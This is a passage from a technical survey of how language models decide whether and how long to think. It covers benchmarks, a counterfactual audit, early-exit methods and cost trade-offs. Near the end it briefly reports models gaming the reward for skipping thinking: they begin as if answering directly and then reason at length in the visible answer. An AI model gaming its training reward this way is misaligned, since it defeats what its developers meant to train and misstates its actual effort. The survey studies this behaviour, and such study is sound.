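On the programming tests, the router beat random allocation by five to seven points, so it did distinguish between some questions. But it did worse than never thinking, which used a third of the tokens or less. On AIME, it beat always thinking by one question out of 30. Ning and colleagues describe the router as saving a moderate number of tokens while preserving accuracy, which is true compared with always thinking but not, on the programming tests, compared with never thinking.

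### OptimalThinkingBench

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) was the first benchmark to score thinking too much and too little together. One half, OverthinkingBench, contains 1,327 general questions in 72 subjects and 133 easy mathematics problems. Llama 4 Maverick, a non-thinking model, wrote the general questions and their answers. The researchers kept a question only if the same model then gave the matching answer in all eight attempts. A typical question asks for the length in centimetres of a steel rod one metre long.

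The other half, UnderthinkingBench, contains problems for which thinking matters more than model size. The researchers started from 100 kinds of puzzle and kept the 11 on which the small Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat the much larger Qwen3-235B without thinking by more than ten points. They generated 50 problems of each kind and added 60 competition mathematics problems.

The UnderthinkingBench score is plain accuracy. For OverthinkingBench, the researchers gave credit only to correct answers that used fewer than t thinking tokens, and averaged the resulting accuracy over all t up to 1,000. A correct answer after T thinking tokens therefore scores 1 − T/1,000, or zero if T is 1,000 or more. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two benchmark scores, 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the lower one.

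| Model | OverthinkingBench score | Thinking tokens on OverthinkingBench | UnderthinkingBench accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6 | 235 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 154 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 71.3 | 706 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, not thinking | 97.4 | 0 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 14.6 | 1,632 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 96.7 | 0 | 18.9% | 31.7 |

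The scoring penalizes tokens heavily on one half and not at all on the other, UnderthinkingBench. On the first half, a model loses a thousandth of a point per token. If a correct answer is worth $1, that is $1,000 per million tokens, 50 times what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. No single token price is consistent with both halves, so a high score doesn't show that a model weighs tokens against accuracy as any actual user would.

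The benchmark also compares models and modes without evaluating a gate's choices. Aggarwal and colleagues ran each hybrid model on every question with thinking on, then with thinking off. They let o3 and GPT-OSS-120B decide how long to think, but didn't compare the results with how the same model would have done with more or less thinking.

The two halves of the benchmark contain such different questions that a gate could do well just by recognising their style. If Qwen3-235B thought on every UnderthinkingBench question and no others, it would score 70.5, almost as much as o3. Claude Sonnet 4 would score 72.9 with the same rule, beating o3. The benchmark also contains hardly any prompts that look easy but are hard, because the filter kept a general question only if Llama answered it correctly all eight times.

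These scores are now mainly of historical interest because they cover models available by October 2025, several generations before the current ones. But *Think Right* (2025) reused the metrics to evaluate a training method.

### The Full-Ledger audit

*A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (Chu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful measurement of what additional thinking is worth. It studies the decision to stop or continue when a model is partway through a problem. The main experiment used all of GSM8K and MATH-500 to test Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

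Each model reasoned through each problem four times, for up to 4,096 tokens. Every 256 tokens, the researchers froze the prefix, meaning the prompt and all the reasoning so far. From exactly the same prefix, they then did two things:

1. They made the model answer immediately, by adding the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and letting it complete the sentence.
2. They let it reason for another 256 tokens and then answer in the same way, four times over. One of the four continuations was the next part of the original reasoning, and the other three were new samples.

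This produced 218,280 frozen prefixes. The value of continuing from prefix s is:

M_s = 1,000 × (average of C₁ to C₄ − S) / (average of L₁ to L₄)

S is 1 if the immediate answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. C₁ to C₄ record the same for the four continuations, and L₁ to L₄ are their lengths in tokens, including the answer. The result is the expected change in correct answers per 1,000 tokens. With continuations of 270 tokens each, the value is 1,000 × 0.5/270 = +1.85 if the immediate answer is wrong and two of the four continuations are correct. It is −0.93 if the immediate answer is correct and one continuation is wrong.

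The researchers used 80% of the problems for fitting their predictors and kept 372 problems for the results.

| Model | Wrong answers that 256 more tokens repaired | Correct answers that 256 more tokens damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.9% | 1.9% |

Another block of thinking rarely spoils a correct answer, but correct answers far outnumber wrong ones. At the held-out prefixes, Qwen3-8B had 18,634 correct answers and 3,686 wrong ones, so one more block at each would spoil about 260 answers and repair about 980. At these average rates, with tokens at $20 per million and a correct answer worth $1, another block is worth its cost if the chance that the current answer is wrong is above about 7%.

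Longer blocks repaired more wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B, 128 tokens repaired 19.0% of wrong answers and 512 tokens repaired 36.0%, but the value per 1,000 tokens fell from 0.137 to 0.090. Short blocks are therefore better when a fixed token budget is shared among problems. If tokens instead cost $20 per million, the longer block is better, with an average net value of about 3.7 cents compared with about 1.7 cents for the shorter one.

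#### Predicting which answers thinking will repair

A wrong answer is worth more thinking only if thinking can fix it, so Chu and colleagues tested how well several signals predict which wrong answers are fixable. They measured the chance that a signal ranks a fixable wrong answer above an unfixable one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The best signal was persistence, the share of the model's last few answers that agree with its current one, which scored about 66% for Qwen3-8B and 67% for the DeepSeek model. The model's confidence in its answer scored 50.1% for Qwen3-8B, so although confidence may help find wrong answers, it didn't help predict which ones more thinking would fix.

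The researchers then tested whether such signals improve decisions. In their simulation, the 372 problems share one token budget, and a controller repeatedly chooses which problem receives the next 256 tokens. The score is accuracy averaged over the course of the budget, so a controller scores higher if it corrects answers sooner.

| Controller | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every problem a turn | 0.851 | 0.813 |
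| Predicts only whether the current answer is wrong | 0.866 | 0.825 |
| Also predicts repair and damage | 0.860 | 0.826 |
| Predicts the value of continuing directly | 0.864 | 0.831 |

Most of the improvement came from recognising wrong answers. Also predicting what further thinking would do to them added a small, statistically reliable gain only on the DeepSeek model, and only with the controller that predicted the value of further thinking directly. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where thinking repaired 10.2% of wrong answers and damaged 0.9% of correct ones, both more elaborate controllers did slightly worse than the one that only predicted errors. The researchers had fitted these controllers on the other two models and didn't adjust them for Llama.

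The audit also shows how much it matters to count the tokens used to produce a signal. Chu and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model a controller that ranked problems by how much four parallel attempts agreed. It scored 0.819 when they ignored the tokens used by the extra attempts and 0.672 when they counted them, which is far below the score for simply taking turns. A controller that used a separate model to grade each reasoning step scored 0.537 for DeepSeek and 0.439 for Qwen3-8B. A study that ignored these extra tokens could have recommended the agreement-based controller.

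#### Looking only one step ahead

All these controllers are myopic, since they score only the next block of thinking. To measure the resulting loss, Chu and colleagues took 64 groups of four problems per model and compared two schedules, both computed with the outcomes known in advance. The greedy schedule always took the block with the greatest immediate improvement per token. The planned schedule used the best order, found by examining all 65,536 possible combinations of progress on the four problems.

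| Schedule | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| Greedy, with perfect knowledge of the next step | 0.820 | 0.791 |
| Planned, with perfect knowledge of all steps | 0.902 | 0.854 |

For Qwen3-8B, a greedy schedule that used the exact effect of each problem's next block of thinking did worse than giving the problems blocks in turn without that information. Most blocks probably change no answers, so the greedy schedule ranks a problem that needs two more blocks no higher than one that will never improve. This is the same myopic mistake as the emergency manager's decision to evacuate without running a simulation, but measured on real language models. No real controller could reach the planned score, because that would require having the results of thinking before the thinking took place.

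A more realistic test used the three new continuations from each prefix to decide whether the original one was worth continuing. This improved on taking turns by 5.4% for the DeepSeek model, but the 1.4% gain for Qwen3-8B could be chance. The test shows that the value of continuing is partly predictable, but it isn't a usable method because it still needs an answer key and three extra samples.

#### Limits of the audit

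The results cover only mathematics problems and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The controllers were simple statistical models, and a stronger one that plans ahead might do better. The measured values also depend on how the researchers asked for the answer. A similarly worded request preserved about 90% of the repairs, but a more forceful instruction changed the results substantially.

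The audit also doesn't evaluate a gate. Its first measurement comes after 256 tokens of thinking, so it can't show whether the model should have started. It tests controllers the researchers added, not the models' own decisions about when to stop.

### What nobody has measured for commercial gates

No published test has measured the regret of the gate in Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Such a test would need the following for a representative set of prompts:

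- the model's accuracy with thinking on the prompts where it chose to skip, which would give the rate of harmful skips
- its accuracy without thinking on the prompts where it chose to think, which would show wasted thinking and damage
- a comparison with random allocation at the same token budget, made separately for each kind of prompt
- the regret at several stated prices

Sun and colleagues came closest to testing this. They ran commercial models at several effort levels and compared the runs with the cheapest level that succeeded. In one experiment, models chose their own effort level, but this didn't test a trained gate.

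One of their results does bear on a commercial gate, since Claude Sonnet 5 decides whether to think when set to low effort. It got 79.7% on AIME 2026 with thinking off and 72.3% at low effort. On GPQA Diamond, it got 81.8% and 78.8%. As with Inkling, low effort did worse than no thinking, which a good gate should avoid. However, the margins of error are wide, and low effort may also shorten the working that the model writes in its visible answer, so the gate may not be the cause. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know which questions Sonnet 5 used thinking on.

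A proper test is affordable. Running 500 prompts 16 times each with an average of 2,000 thinking tokens takes 16 million tokens, or $320 at Opus 5.5's output price, and the runs without thinking would add less. But outsiders can't run a forced-mode comparison on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, and they can force Claude Haiku 5.5 to skip thinking but not to think. Harmful skips are therefore the hardest errors for them to measure, and only the companies can currently count them directly.

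## Deciding before an answer, after a first answer, or midway

Before the model writes anything, most of the gates described so far decide whether it should think. A system can also write a quick answer and then decide whether to think about the question, or start thinking and periodically decide whether to continue. Waiting gives the system more evidence about the gain from thinking, but collecting that evidence uses tokens and time.

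| When the system decides | What it can use | What the evidence costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before an answer | The prompt and the model's internal state after reading it | Almost nothing |
| After a first answer | Also the answer, and how sure the model was when it wrote it | The tokens of the answer and of any check |
| Midway | Also the working so far, and the answer it currently points to | The thinking so far, plus the tokens of each check |

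### Before an answer

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Thinking: Large Language Models Know When to Think in Latent Space*, use self-consistency, the agreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question, as a sign of whether thinking is necessary. They found that models need extended thinking to correctly answer questions with low agreement. Sampling several answers to every question would use up many of the tokens saved by skipping thinking, so they trained a small network, Sonata, to predict the agreement instead.

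Sonata predicts the level of agreement from the hidden states in the model's last layer, which the model computes as it reads the prompt and would use to choose its first token. The researchers trained the network in advance on a calibration set of questions. The system uses the prediction to set a thinking budget before thinking begins. This adds less than a thousandth to the computation.

The researchers tested Sonata on Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters and on GPT-OSS-120B, using mathematics, science and programming questions. It cut thinking tokens by 20% to 60% at the same accuracy, or raised accuracy by up to 2% with the same number of tokens. Apple's page for the study reports a 20% to 80% cut in tokens and an accuracy gain of up to 5% for a slightly different set of models and tests, so the reduction in tokens seems to depend a good deal on the choice of models and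 tests.

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. If it answers 50 every time to the earlier question about a temperature rise of 10 °C, its agreement is perfect and its accuracy is zero. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, say that what Sonata calls self-consistency is a prediction of the share of non-thinking answers that are correct. A budget that rose whenever that share was low would also rise on problems the model can't solve even with thinking. Zheng and Chen add that Sonata also predicts the gain from thinking, which is the quantity a gate needs.

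### After a first answer

Once the model has written a quick answer, the system can judge both the question and that answer. In *When to Think Deeply*, He and Feng (2026) call their version Inhibitory Deliberation, by analogy with how people hold back a first impulse. It uses two 7-billion-parameter models, a fast one that writes only a final answer and a slow one that reasons at length.

1. The fast model answers in about five tokens.
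2. The system records evidence about the answer. This includes the average log-probability of its tokens, the margin between the model's first and second choices for each token, whether the answer has a valid format, how long it took, and any sign of repetition or truncation.
3. A separate network, the controller, reads the question, the fast answer and the evidence. It predicts how much better the slow model's answer would be and how many tokens the slow model would use.
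4. If the predicted improvement minus the predicted cost reaches a threshold, the system discards the fast answer and the slow model solves the problem. Otherwise the user gets the fast answer.

He and Feng define the utility of an answer as:

U = αA − λC − ρF

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the number of tokens, and F is a penalty for a malformed answer. The weights α, λ and ρ set how much each matters. By the time the system decides, it has already used the fast model's tokens, so they count equally against both options and cancel out. The difference between calling the slow model (s) and keeping the fast answer (f) is:

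U_s − U_f = α(A_s − A_f) − ρ(F_s − F_f) − λC_s

Averaged over many attempts, A_s − A_f is the slow model's gain in accuracy over the fast one, which is the value of computation for the whole slow solution. He and Feng trained the controller on both models' attempts at the same problems, scored with an answer key, so it learned from how often the slow model helped rather than from the fast model's estimates of how often it would be wrong.

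They tested the system on 5,000 problems, half from GSM8K and half harder. The controller called the slow model on 410 of them, and He and Feng compared its selection with other ways of choosing 410 problems. The counts of repaired and spoiled answers below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| How the system chose problems for the slow model | Accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Average tokens | Utility |
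|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None chosen | 47.90% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.4789 |
| At random | 46.76% | 55 | 112 | 518 | 0.4517 |
| Smallest margin between first and second choices | 47.84% | 47 | 50 | 715 | 0.4571 |
| Lowest average log-probability | 48.22% | 87 | 71 | 583 | 0.4646 |
| Inhibitory Deliberation | 48.92% | 111 | 60 | 519 | 0.4731 |

The controller picked better problems than either confidence measure did, mainly because of the harder half. On GSM8K, however, choosing by log-probability did slightly better (61.04% against 60.96%).

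However, the system would have scored higher on He and Feng's utility measure if it had never called the slow model. They had set the threshold to maximise accuracy, rather than utility, under a limit on slow calls. Each slow call used about 6,300 tokens, and each additional correct answer took about 50,000. At $20 per million tokens, each additional correct answer cost $1.01, slightly more than the $1 it is worth in the earlier examples.

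The random choices also show that the slow model turned twice as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. It was the weaker of the two models on these problems, so the experiment tests the choice between two models more than how much a single model gains from thinking.

Confidence alone also doesn't show whether thinking will help. *ThinkJev* (2026) tested a gate that turned on thinking when the model's quick answer had low confidence. On date comparisons and multistep arithmetic, the gate sent nearly every question to thinking, and accuracy rose from below 40% to at least 99%. In two other groups of questions, the low-confidence answers were often wrong, but thinking corrected few of them and made some right answers wrong.

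A system can also check a first answer by asking for a second. In *DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the model writes two quick drafts, keeps the answer if they agree and thinks if they don't. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the drafts agreed on 78% of problems, and 90.8% of the agreed answers were right. The system's overall accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 76.6% for never thinking and 85.6% for always thinking, though the lead over always thinking could be due to chance. Its total token use, including the drafts, was 35% lower than always thinking's.

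Agreement is much less informative on multiple-choice questions, because drafts often agree by chance. If pᵢ is the probability of choosing option i, two drafts agree with probability Σ pᵢ². A model that picks one wrong option 60% of the time will pick it in both drafts 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues found almost no relation between agreement and correctness on the hardest multiple-choice test they tried, and they exclude such tests from the method.

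### Midway

While a model is thinking, the system can estimate the probability that the answer would be right if the model stopped now, and the probability that the final answer will be right if it continues. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) calls the first probability the commitment and the second the verdict. The decision to stop depends on both. If the verdict is 80% and the commitment is 90%, more thinking will probably do harm. If the commitment is 30% with the same verdict, stopping would give up a good chance of a correct answer.

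#### Allocating attempts with a scorer

A method from MIT uses an estimate of the verdict. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, start from a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a partial solution. They read its score as p, the probability that continuing from that point will lead to a correct answer. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a probability C that at least one succeeds, the system therefore needs this many attempts, rounded up:

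N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

With C set to 99%, the system needs two attempts if p is 90%, seven if it is 50% and 44 if it is 10%.

Existing scorers were badly overconfident, especially on hard problems and with weaker solvers. To correct this, Park and colleagues continued partial solutions to 500 training questions several times each and counted how often the continuations succeeded. They then retrained the scorer's last layer to predict a range for p instead of a single number, and used the 10th percentile as a cautious estimate.

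The table shows the results when the system could make up to 64 attempts and returned the highest-scoring one. The average number of attempts is in brackets.

| Solver and test | One attempt | Always 64 attempts | Original scorer sets the number | Corrected scorer sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% (1) | 62.2% (23) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (1) | 83.7% (15) |
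| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% (1) | 18.0% (62) |

The original scorer overrated answers so much that the system almost always stopped after one attempt. With the corrected scorer, the system kept most of the benefit on MATH-500 while using about a quarter to a third of the attempts. On the harder AIME problems, it saved almost no attempts.

In this test the scorer receives only the question, so the system decides before it starts answering. The midway version uses beam search, which keeps eight partial solutions, tries up to eight next steps for each and keeps the best eight results. When the scorer set the number of next steps, R1-Qwen-7B used 37% as many generations on MATH-500 and its accuracy rose from 82.8% to 87.4%. MIT's *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems* reports a general saving of up to half the computation. These figures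 count only the solver's computation. In Chu and colleagues' audit, the scorer's computation was large enough to make a similar controller worse than taking turns.

The formula also leaves out the cost of an attempt. As p falls towards zero, N grows without limit, so the system makes the most attempts on the problems it is least likely to solve. Suppose an attempt costs 3 cents and a correct answer is worth $1. If p is 1%, even the first attempt is worth only 1 cent on average, but the formula gives 459 attempts, which the cap reduces to 64. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the system could instead answer "I don't know" or pass such problems to a stronger model.

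#### Stopping early

Early exit means ending the thinking once the model seems to have its answer. When the model writes a transition such as "Wait", DEER (Yang et al., 2026) has it write a trial answer, and thinking ends if its confidence in that answer is high enough (*SOMA*, 2026).

Other methods stop when several trial answers in a row agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 rules of this type on mathematics problems, and none met the limits they had set in advance for lost accuracy and minimum savings. On one problem, a model gave 37 as its trial answer ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. A rule that required twelve trial answers in a row to agree saved 32% of the tokens, but in 216 cases it stopped at an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of those cases the model would have corrected a mistake,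 and in only 16 would it have abandoned a right answer for a wrong one.

DEER passed the same tests, with savings of 28% and a loss of as little as 0.3 points of accuracy. One reason for the difference may be that an early request forces the model to name an answer before it has one. When Mo and colleagues worded the request differently in the first tenth of the reasoning, the model's answer changed 54% of the time.

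Zheng and Chen combine early exit with a decision after a first answer. Their system uses Qwen3.5-4B on questions that come with a list of possible answers:

- **Starting:** the system first reads off the model's probabilities for the listed answers without any thinking. Two small statistical models estimate the chance that thinking would repair the leading answer and the chance that it would spoil it. Thinking starts only if the difference, which is the gain from thinking, is above a threshold.
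- **Stopping:** at selected sentence endings, the system asks for the probabilities again, and it ends the thinking once they are concentrated enough on one answer.

On 768 questions, the system was right 84.4% of the time and took 5.1 seconds per question. Always thinking for up to 1,024 tokens scored 85.6% and took 9.4 seconds. A fixed budget of 512 tokens, which produced about as much output as the system did, scored 77.1%. Zheng and Chen chose the starting threshold so that about three quarters of questions would get some thinking, so it doesn't reflect a stated trade-off between accuracy and computation.

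### A prompt gate, a checked answer and always thinking

An invented example shows when it is worth waiting for a first answer. Suppose a system receives 1,000 prompts and a correct answer is worth $1. Thinking takes 2,000 tokens, which cost 4 cents at $20 per million, and produces a correct answer 95% of the time, regardless of the prompt or whether the quick answer was right. Quick answers are right on 95% of the 800 prompts that look easy and 20% of the 200 that look hard, for a total of 760 + 40 = 800 prompts.

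A gate that sees only the prompt turns on thinking for the 200 prompts that look hard. Alternatively, the model can answer every prompt quickly, check each answer for half a cent, and think only if the check rejects the answer. Let a be the check's accuracy, the probability that it judges any given answer correctly.

The check accepts 800a right answers. It wrongly rejects 800(1 − a) right answers and correctly rejects 200a wrong ones, and thinking gets 95% of both groups right. That makes 760 + 230a correct answers, with thinking on 800 − 600a prompts. In dollars, the net value is:

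(760 + 230a) − 0.04 × (800 − 600a) − 5 = 723 + 254a

| Policy | Correct answers | Prompts with thinking | Cost of thinking and checks | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never think | 800 | 0 | $0 | $800.00 |
| Always think | 950 | 1,000 | $40.00 | $910.00 |
| Gate on the prompt alone | 950 | 200 | $8.00 | $942.00 |
| Quick answer, 80% accurate check | 944 | 320 | $17.80 | $926.20 |
| Quick answer, 90% accurate check | 967 | 260 | $15.40 | $951.60 |
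| Quick answer, perfect check | 990 | 200 | $13.00 | $977.00 |

Checking the first answer beats always thinking once the check is more than 73.6% accurate, and it becomes the best policy above 86.2%. If thinking used ten times as many tokens, the 86.2% threshold would rise to about 93%, because each false alarm would cost 40 cents.

A model's own check of its answer may fall well short of this. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to verify its quick drafts, it detected only 22.2% of the wrong ones. Even if such a check never rejected a right answer, its net value in the example would be about $835, which is less than the net value of always thinking.

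### Confident mistakes

The 86.2% threshold assumes that the check's mistakes are spread evenly across prompts. But a check that uses the model's confidence is more likely to fail when the model is confidently wrong. If it correctly judges every answer to a hard-looking prompt but accepts every answer to an easy-looking one, it misses only the 40 wrong answers among the easy-looking prompts, so it is 96% accurate. The system then gets 952 answers right and has a net value of $940.60, slightly less than with the gate, which costs nothing to consult. If the mistakes of a 96% accurate check were spread evenly, the net value would be about $967.

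Real systems show the same weakness. Of the 59 MATH-500 problems that Lee and colleagues' system got wrong, 36 were cases where both drafts agreed on the wrong answer. Thinking wouldn't have fixed most of these, because a perfect choice between the two modes would still have left 44 errors. Waiting for confidence to rise doesn't solve this either. *SanSi* (2026) studied a model that passes each question repeatedly through the same layers, and found that its confidence kept rising on wrong answers as well as right ones. Stopping when the model was confident, or when its answer was stable, did no better than using a fixed number of passes. DEER's results show that confidence can still save tokens on average, but a rule with a good average can still fail on confident mistakes.

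Controllers trained on answer keys, such as He and Feng's, can in principle learn that a certain kind of confident answer is often wrong, but only if something in the evidence distinguishes those answers from confident answers that are right.

An outside check doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Running a program on test cases, for example, can expose a bug even when the model's confidence was high. Lee and colleagues accepted a program if it passed the same tests that later decided its score, so every accepted program was scored as correct. When the system could see only half of each problem's tests, between 92.5% and 98.1% of the accepted programs passed the full set, depending on the size of the model. Tests like these also made it possible to retry at higher effort after a failure.

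An outside check can still fail if it tests the wrong thing. On the question about a temperature rise of 10 °C, a unit converter would confirm that 10 °C is 50 °F. Catching the mistake would require converting two temperatures 10 °C apart and comparing the results, and a model that has misread the question has no reason to do that.

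## Why easy-looking prompts escape a learned gate

A deceptively easy prompt resembles prompts that the model answers correctly at once but has a different answer, so the quick reply is confident and wrong. One example is the earlier question about a temperature rise of 10 °C. A short argument suggests that a learned gate will skip thinking on such prompts even if its training works exactly as intended:

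1. The gate chooses before the model has written anything, so it can use only the prompt and the model's internal state after reading it.
2. Training teaches the gate to turn on thinking for a group of prompts it can't tell apart only if the average gain in the group exceeds the price.
3. A deceptively easy prompt falls into a group that consists mostly of easy prompts.
4. The average gain in that group is below the price.

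Skipping thinking is right on average for easy-looking prompts, so the gate skips it on all of them, including the few where thinking would have helped most.

Tests on easy problems support the claim that extra reasoning helps little on average. In *DyCon*, signals that made models stop reasoning early noticeably lowered accuracy on AIME and olympiad problems but had much less effect on the easier GSM8K. However, an average over GSM8K can't show whether a few of its problems needed the extra reasoning.

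### A thousand look-alike prompts

Suppose a gate can't tell 1,000 prompts apart. Thinking adds 0.01 to the chance of a correct answer on 980 of them and 0.8 on the other 20, which look easy but are hard. The model earns 1 point for each correct answer and loses 0.03 points for each prompt it thinks about.

| Policy | Gain | Cost | Net value | Net value if errors on the 20 matter ten times as much |
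|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Think about all 1,000 | 25.8 | 30 | −4.2 | +139.8 |
| Think about only the 20 | 16 | 0.6 | +15.4 | +159.4 |

Without further information, the gate should skip thinking on all 1,000 prompts. Identifying the 20 deceptively easy ones would add 15.4 in value, enough to justify a perfect test that uses up to about 0.015 per prompt. The choice to skip is close, since with 26 such prompts instead of 20, thinking about all 1,000 would be the better policy.

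An imperfect signal could still be useful. If the gate turns on thinking for a share h of the 20 deceptively easy prompts and a share f of the other 980, the net value is 15.4h − 19.6f, which is positive when h is more than about 1.27 times f. A signal that picked out half of the 20 and a tenth of the 980 would have a net value of about 5.7.

In the last column, errors on the 20 prompts matter ten times as much as other errors, perhaps because they concern medicine doses. Thinking about everything then gains 169.8, while the penalty for thinking is still 30. Thinking about everything becomes worthwhile once those errors matter about 1.3 times as much as the others. But the usual training rewards give every correct answer the same credit, so a gate trained on them would still skip thinking on all 1,000 prompts.

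A developer could instead weight each training problem by the harm a wrong answer would do. In this example, weighting would correct the gate's choice even if the gate still couldn't recognise the 20 prompts, because it would raise the average gain for the whole group. But someone would have to assign the weights, and the same question can matter a great deal to one user and hardly at all to another. Users can partly compensate by choosing a higher effort setting. In the example, thinking about everything is worthwhile at any price below 0.0258. But people tend to raise the effort for questions that look hard, not for easy-looking ones like these.

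### Where the argument can fail

The gate may have better information than the argument assumes. A question about a 10 °C rise is worded differently from one about a 10 °C reading, so the model's internal state probably differs too, and a gate can learn to respond to any such difference. Training also provides strong evidence about each deceptively easy prompt it includes. If a model is right 10% of the time without thinking and 90% of the time with it, eight attempts in each mode typically show a difference more than five times its standard error. The gate is less certain to recognise a new prompt of the same kind.

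Contrast pairs make that more likely. A developer could train on the question about the rise together with "The temperature is 10 °C. What is that in Fahrenheit?" The two questions use the same numbers and units, so the gate can get the best reward on both only by responding to the difference in meaning, or at least to a word such as "rose" that goes with it. A gate that learned only the word would miss the same trap in "How much warmer is it, in Fahrenheit, if it is 10 °C warmer?"

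Contrast pairs also cover only the traps that somebody has thought of, and they make traps far more common in training than in ordinary use. If half of the look-alike prompts in training were traps, the average gain from thinking would be about 0.4, and a gate that still couldn't tell the traps from the rest would learn to turn thinking on for all of them.

Thinking may also fail to correct the quick answer, in which case skipping it does no harm. Oh and Gobet describe a "prefix dominance trap", in which a model that starts with a poor approach seldom recovers by checking its work. They put the loss of accuracy at almost 20%, citing experiments by Luo and colleagues. They propose having the system assess the task and pick a strategy before it starts writing, but they haven't tested the idea.

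On multiple-choice theory-of-mind questions, Gong and colleagues found that models often started their reasoning from one of the options and worked backwards to justify it. Models did this less when they had to reach a conclusion first and then compare it with the options.

A model can also make the same mistake with or without thinking. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how much different sources influenced Qwen3 32B and three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A source with specious numbers influenced them about as much as a plausible one, although a source with a specious method had almost no influence. Turning on thinking changed the size of some effects, but all four models still failed to discount the specious numbers. A gate that skips thinking on a prompt like this loses no accuracy, because the model would have made the same mistake with thinking on.

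Thinking can also make a model's answer worse. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) categorized errors that models made only in thinking mode, where reasoning overrode an initially correct answer. Two prominent causes were reading too much into the question and applying a rule where it didn't belong. The gate does better to skip thinking on such prompts.

The value of recognising the deceptively easy prompts depends on how much thinking improves accuracy on them. If thinking raised accuracy on the 20 by 0.1 instead of 0.8, recognising them would be worth only 1.4 instead of 15.4. Even if errors on them mattered ten times as much, with the smaller gain, thinking about everything would gain 29.8 and cost 30, so skipping would still be better. Finding out which case applies requires measuring the gain on such prompts through forced-mode comparisons.

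Finally, a model that skips its thinking section may still reason in its answer. AdaptThink and Thinkless both give a correct answer a larger reward if the model skipped thinking, which they judge by how the response begins. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) notes that a model can therefore earn the larger reward by starting as if to answer directly and then reasoning at length. After a similar model, AutoThink, completed its first stage of training, its supposedly non-thinking responses to the 2024 AIME problems averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking responses.

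*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found a related problem in Qwen3 models, which could only partly suppress their reasoning in non-thinking mode. Some responses had an empty thinking section followed by reasoning in the visible answer. A model that does this might avoid the trap in the temperature question by reasoning as it writes its answer. Leaving the thinking section empty would then do no harm, but it might not save many tokens.

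### A skip leaves little to inspect

When a model thinks and still gives a wrong answer, a developer with access to its reasoning can look there for the mistake. A true skip leaves no reasoning to check. A log can record that the model didn't think, but not what it would have answered if it had.

Developers could look for these errors by rerunning a random sample of skipped prompts with thinking on. In the example, rerunning all 1,000 would cost 30 and produce about 26 more correct answers, 16 of them on the deceptively easy prompts. Prompts where the two answers differed would be good candidates for new training examples, once someone had checked which answer was right, by hand or against an answer key. This method would miss any errors the model also makes with thinking on.

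As a gate learns to skip thinking on a group of prompts, the model makes fewer attempts at them with thinking, so training has fewer chances to reveal the exceptions that need it. AdaptThink avoids this by forcing half of all attempts to include thinking. If the gate chose freely, the model might stop thinking on the whole group before the exceptions had any effect on the gate.

### When people reconsider

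Psychologists have long studied how people respond to questions with a tempting wrong answer. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) contains the best-known example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

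Frederick combined this question with two similar ones to make the Cognitive Reflection Test and gave it to 3,428 people, mostly American university students. A third of them got all three questions wrong, and only 17% got all three right. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had the highest scores, and even there only 48% got all three right.

People who wrongly answered 10 cents also thought the question was easier. They estimated that 92% of people would get it right, compared with 62% for those who correctly answered 5 cents. Frederick found that people did much better on a question about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, where the banana costs 13 cents more. Both problems can be solved by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result, but an answer doesn't come to mind as readily for the second, so people are more likely to work it out.

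#### Does reflection correct the answer?

Frederick originally believed that anyone who reflected on the 10-cent answer for a moment would see the mistake, and that noticing it was nearly the same as solving the problem. His later work with Andrew Meyer contradicts this. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) reports that 13% of people solved the problem without help, and 23% did after a warning to be careful because many people miss it. Telling people that the answer isn't 10 cents raised the success rate by 16 to 23 percentage points, but many still got it wrong. When asked to consider whether the answer could be 5 cents, 31% answered correctly.

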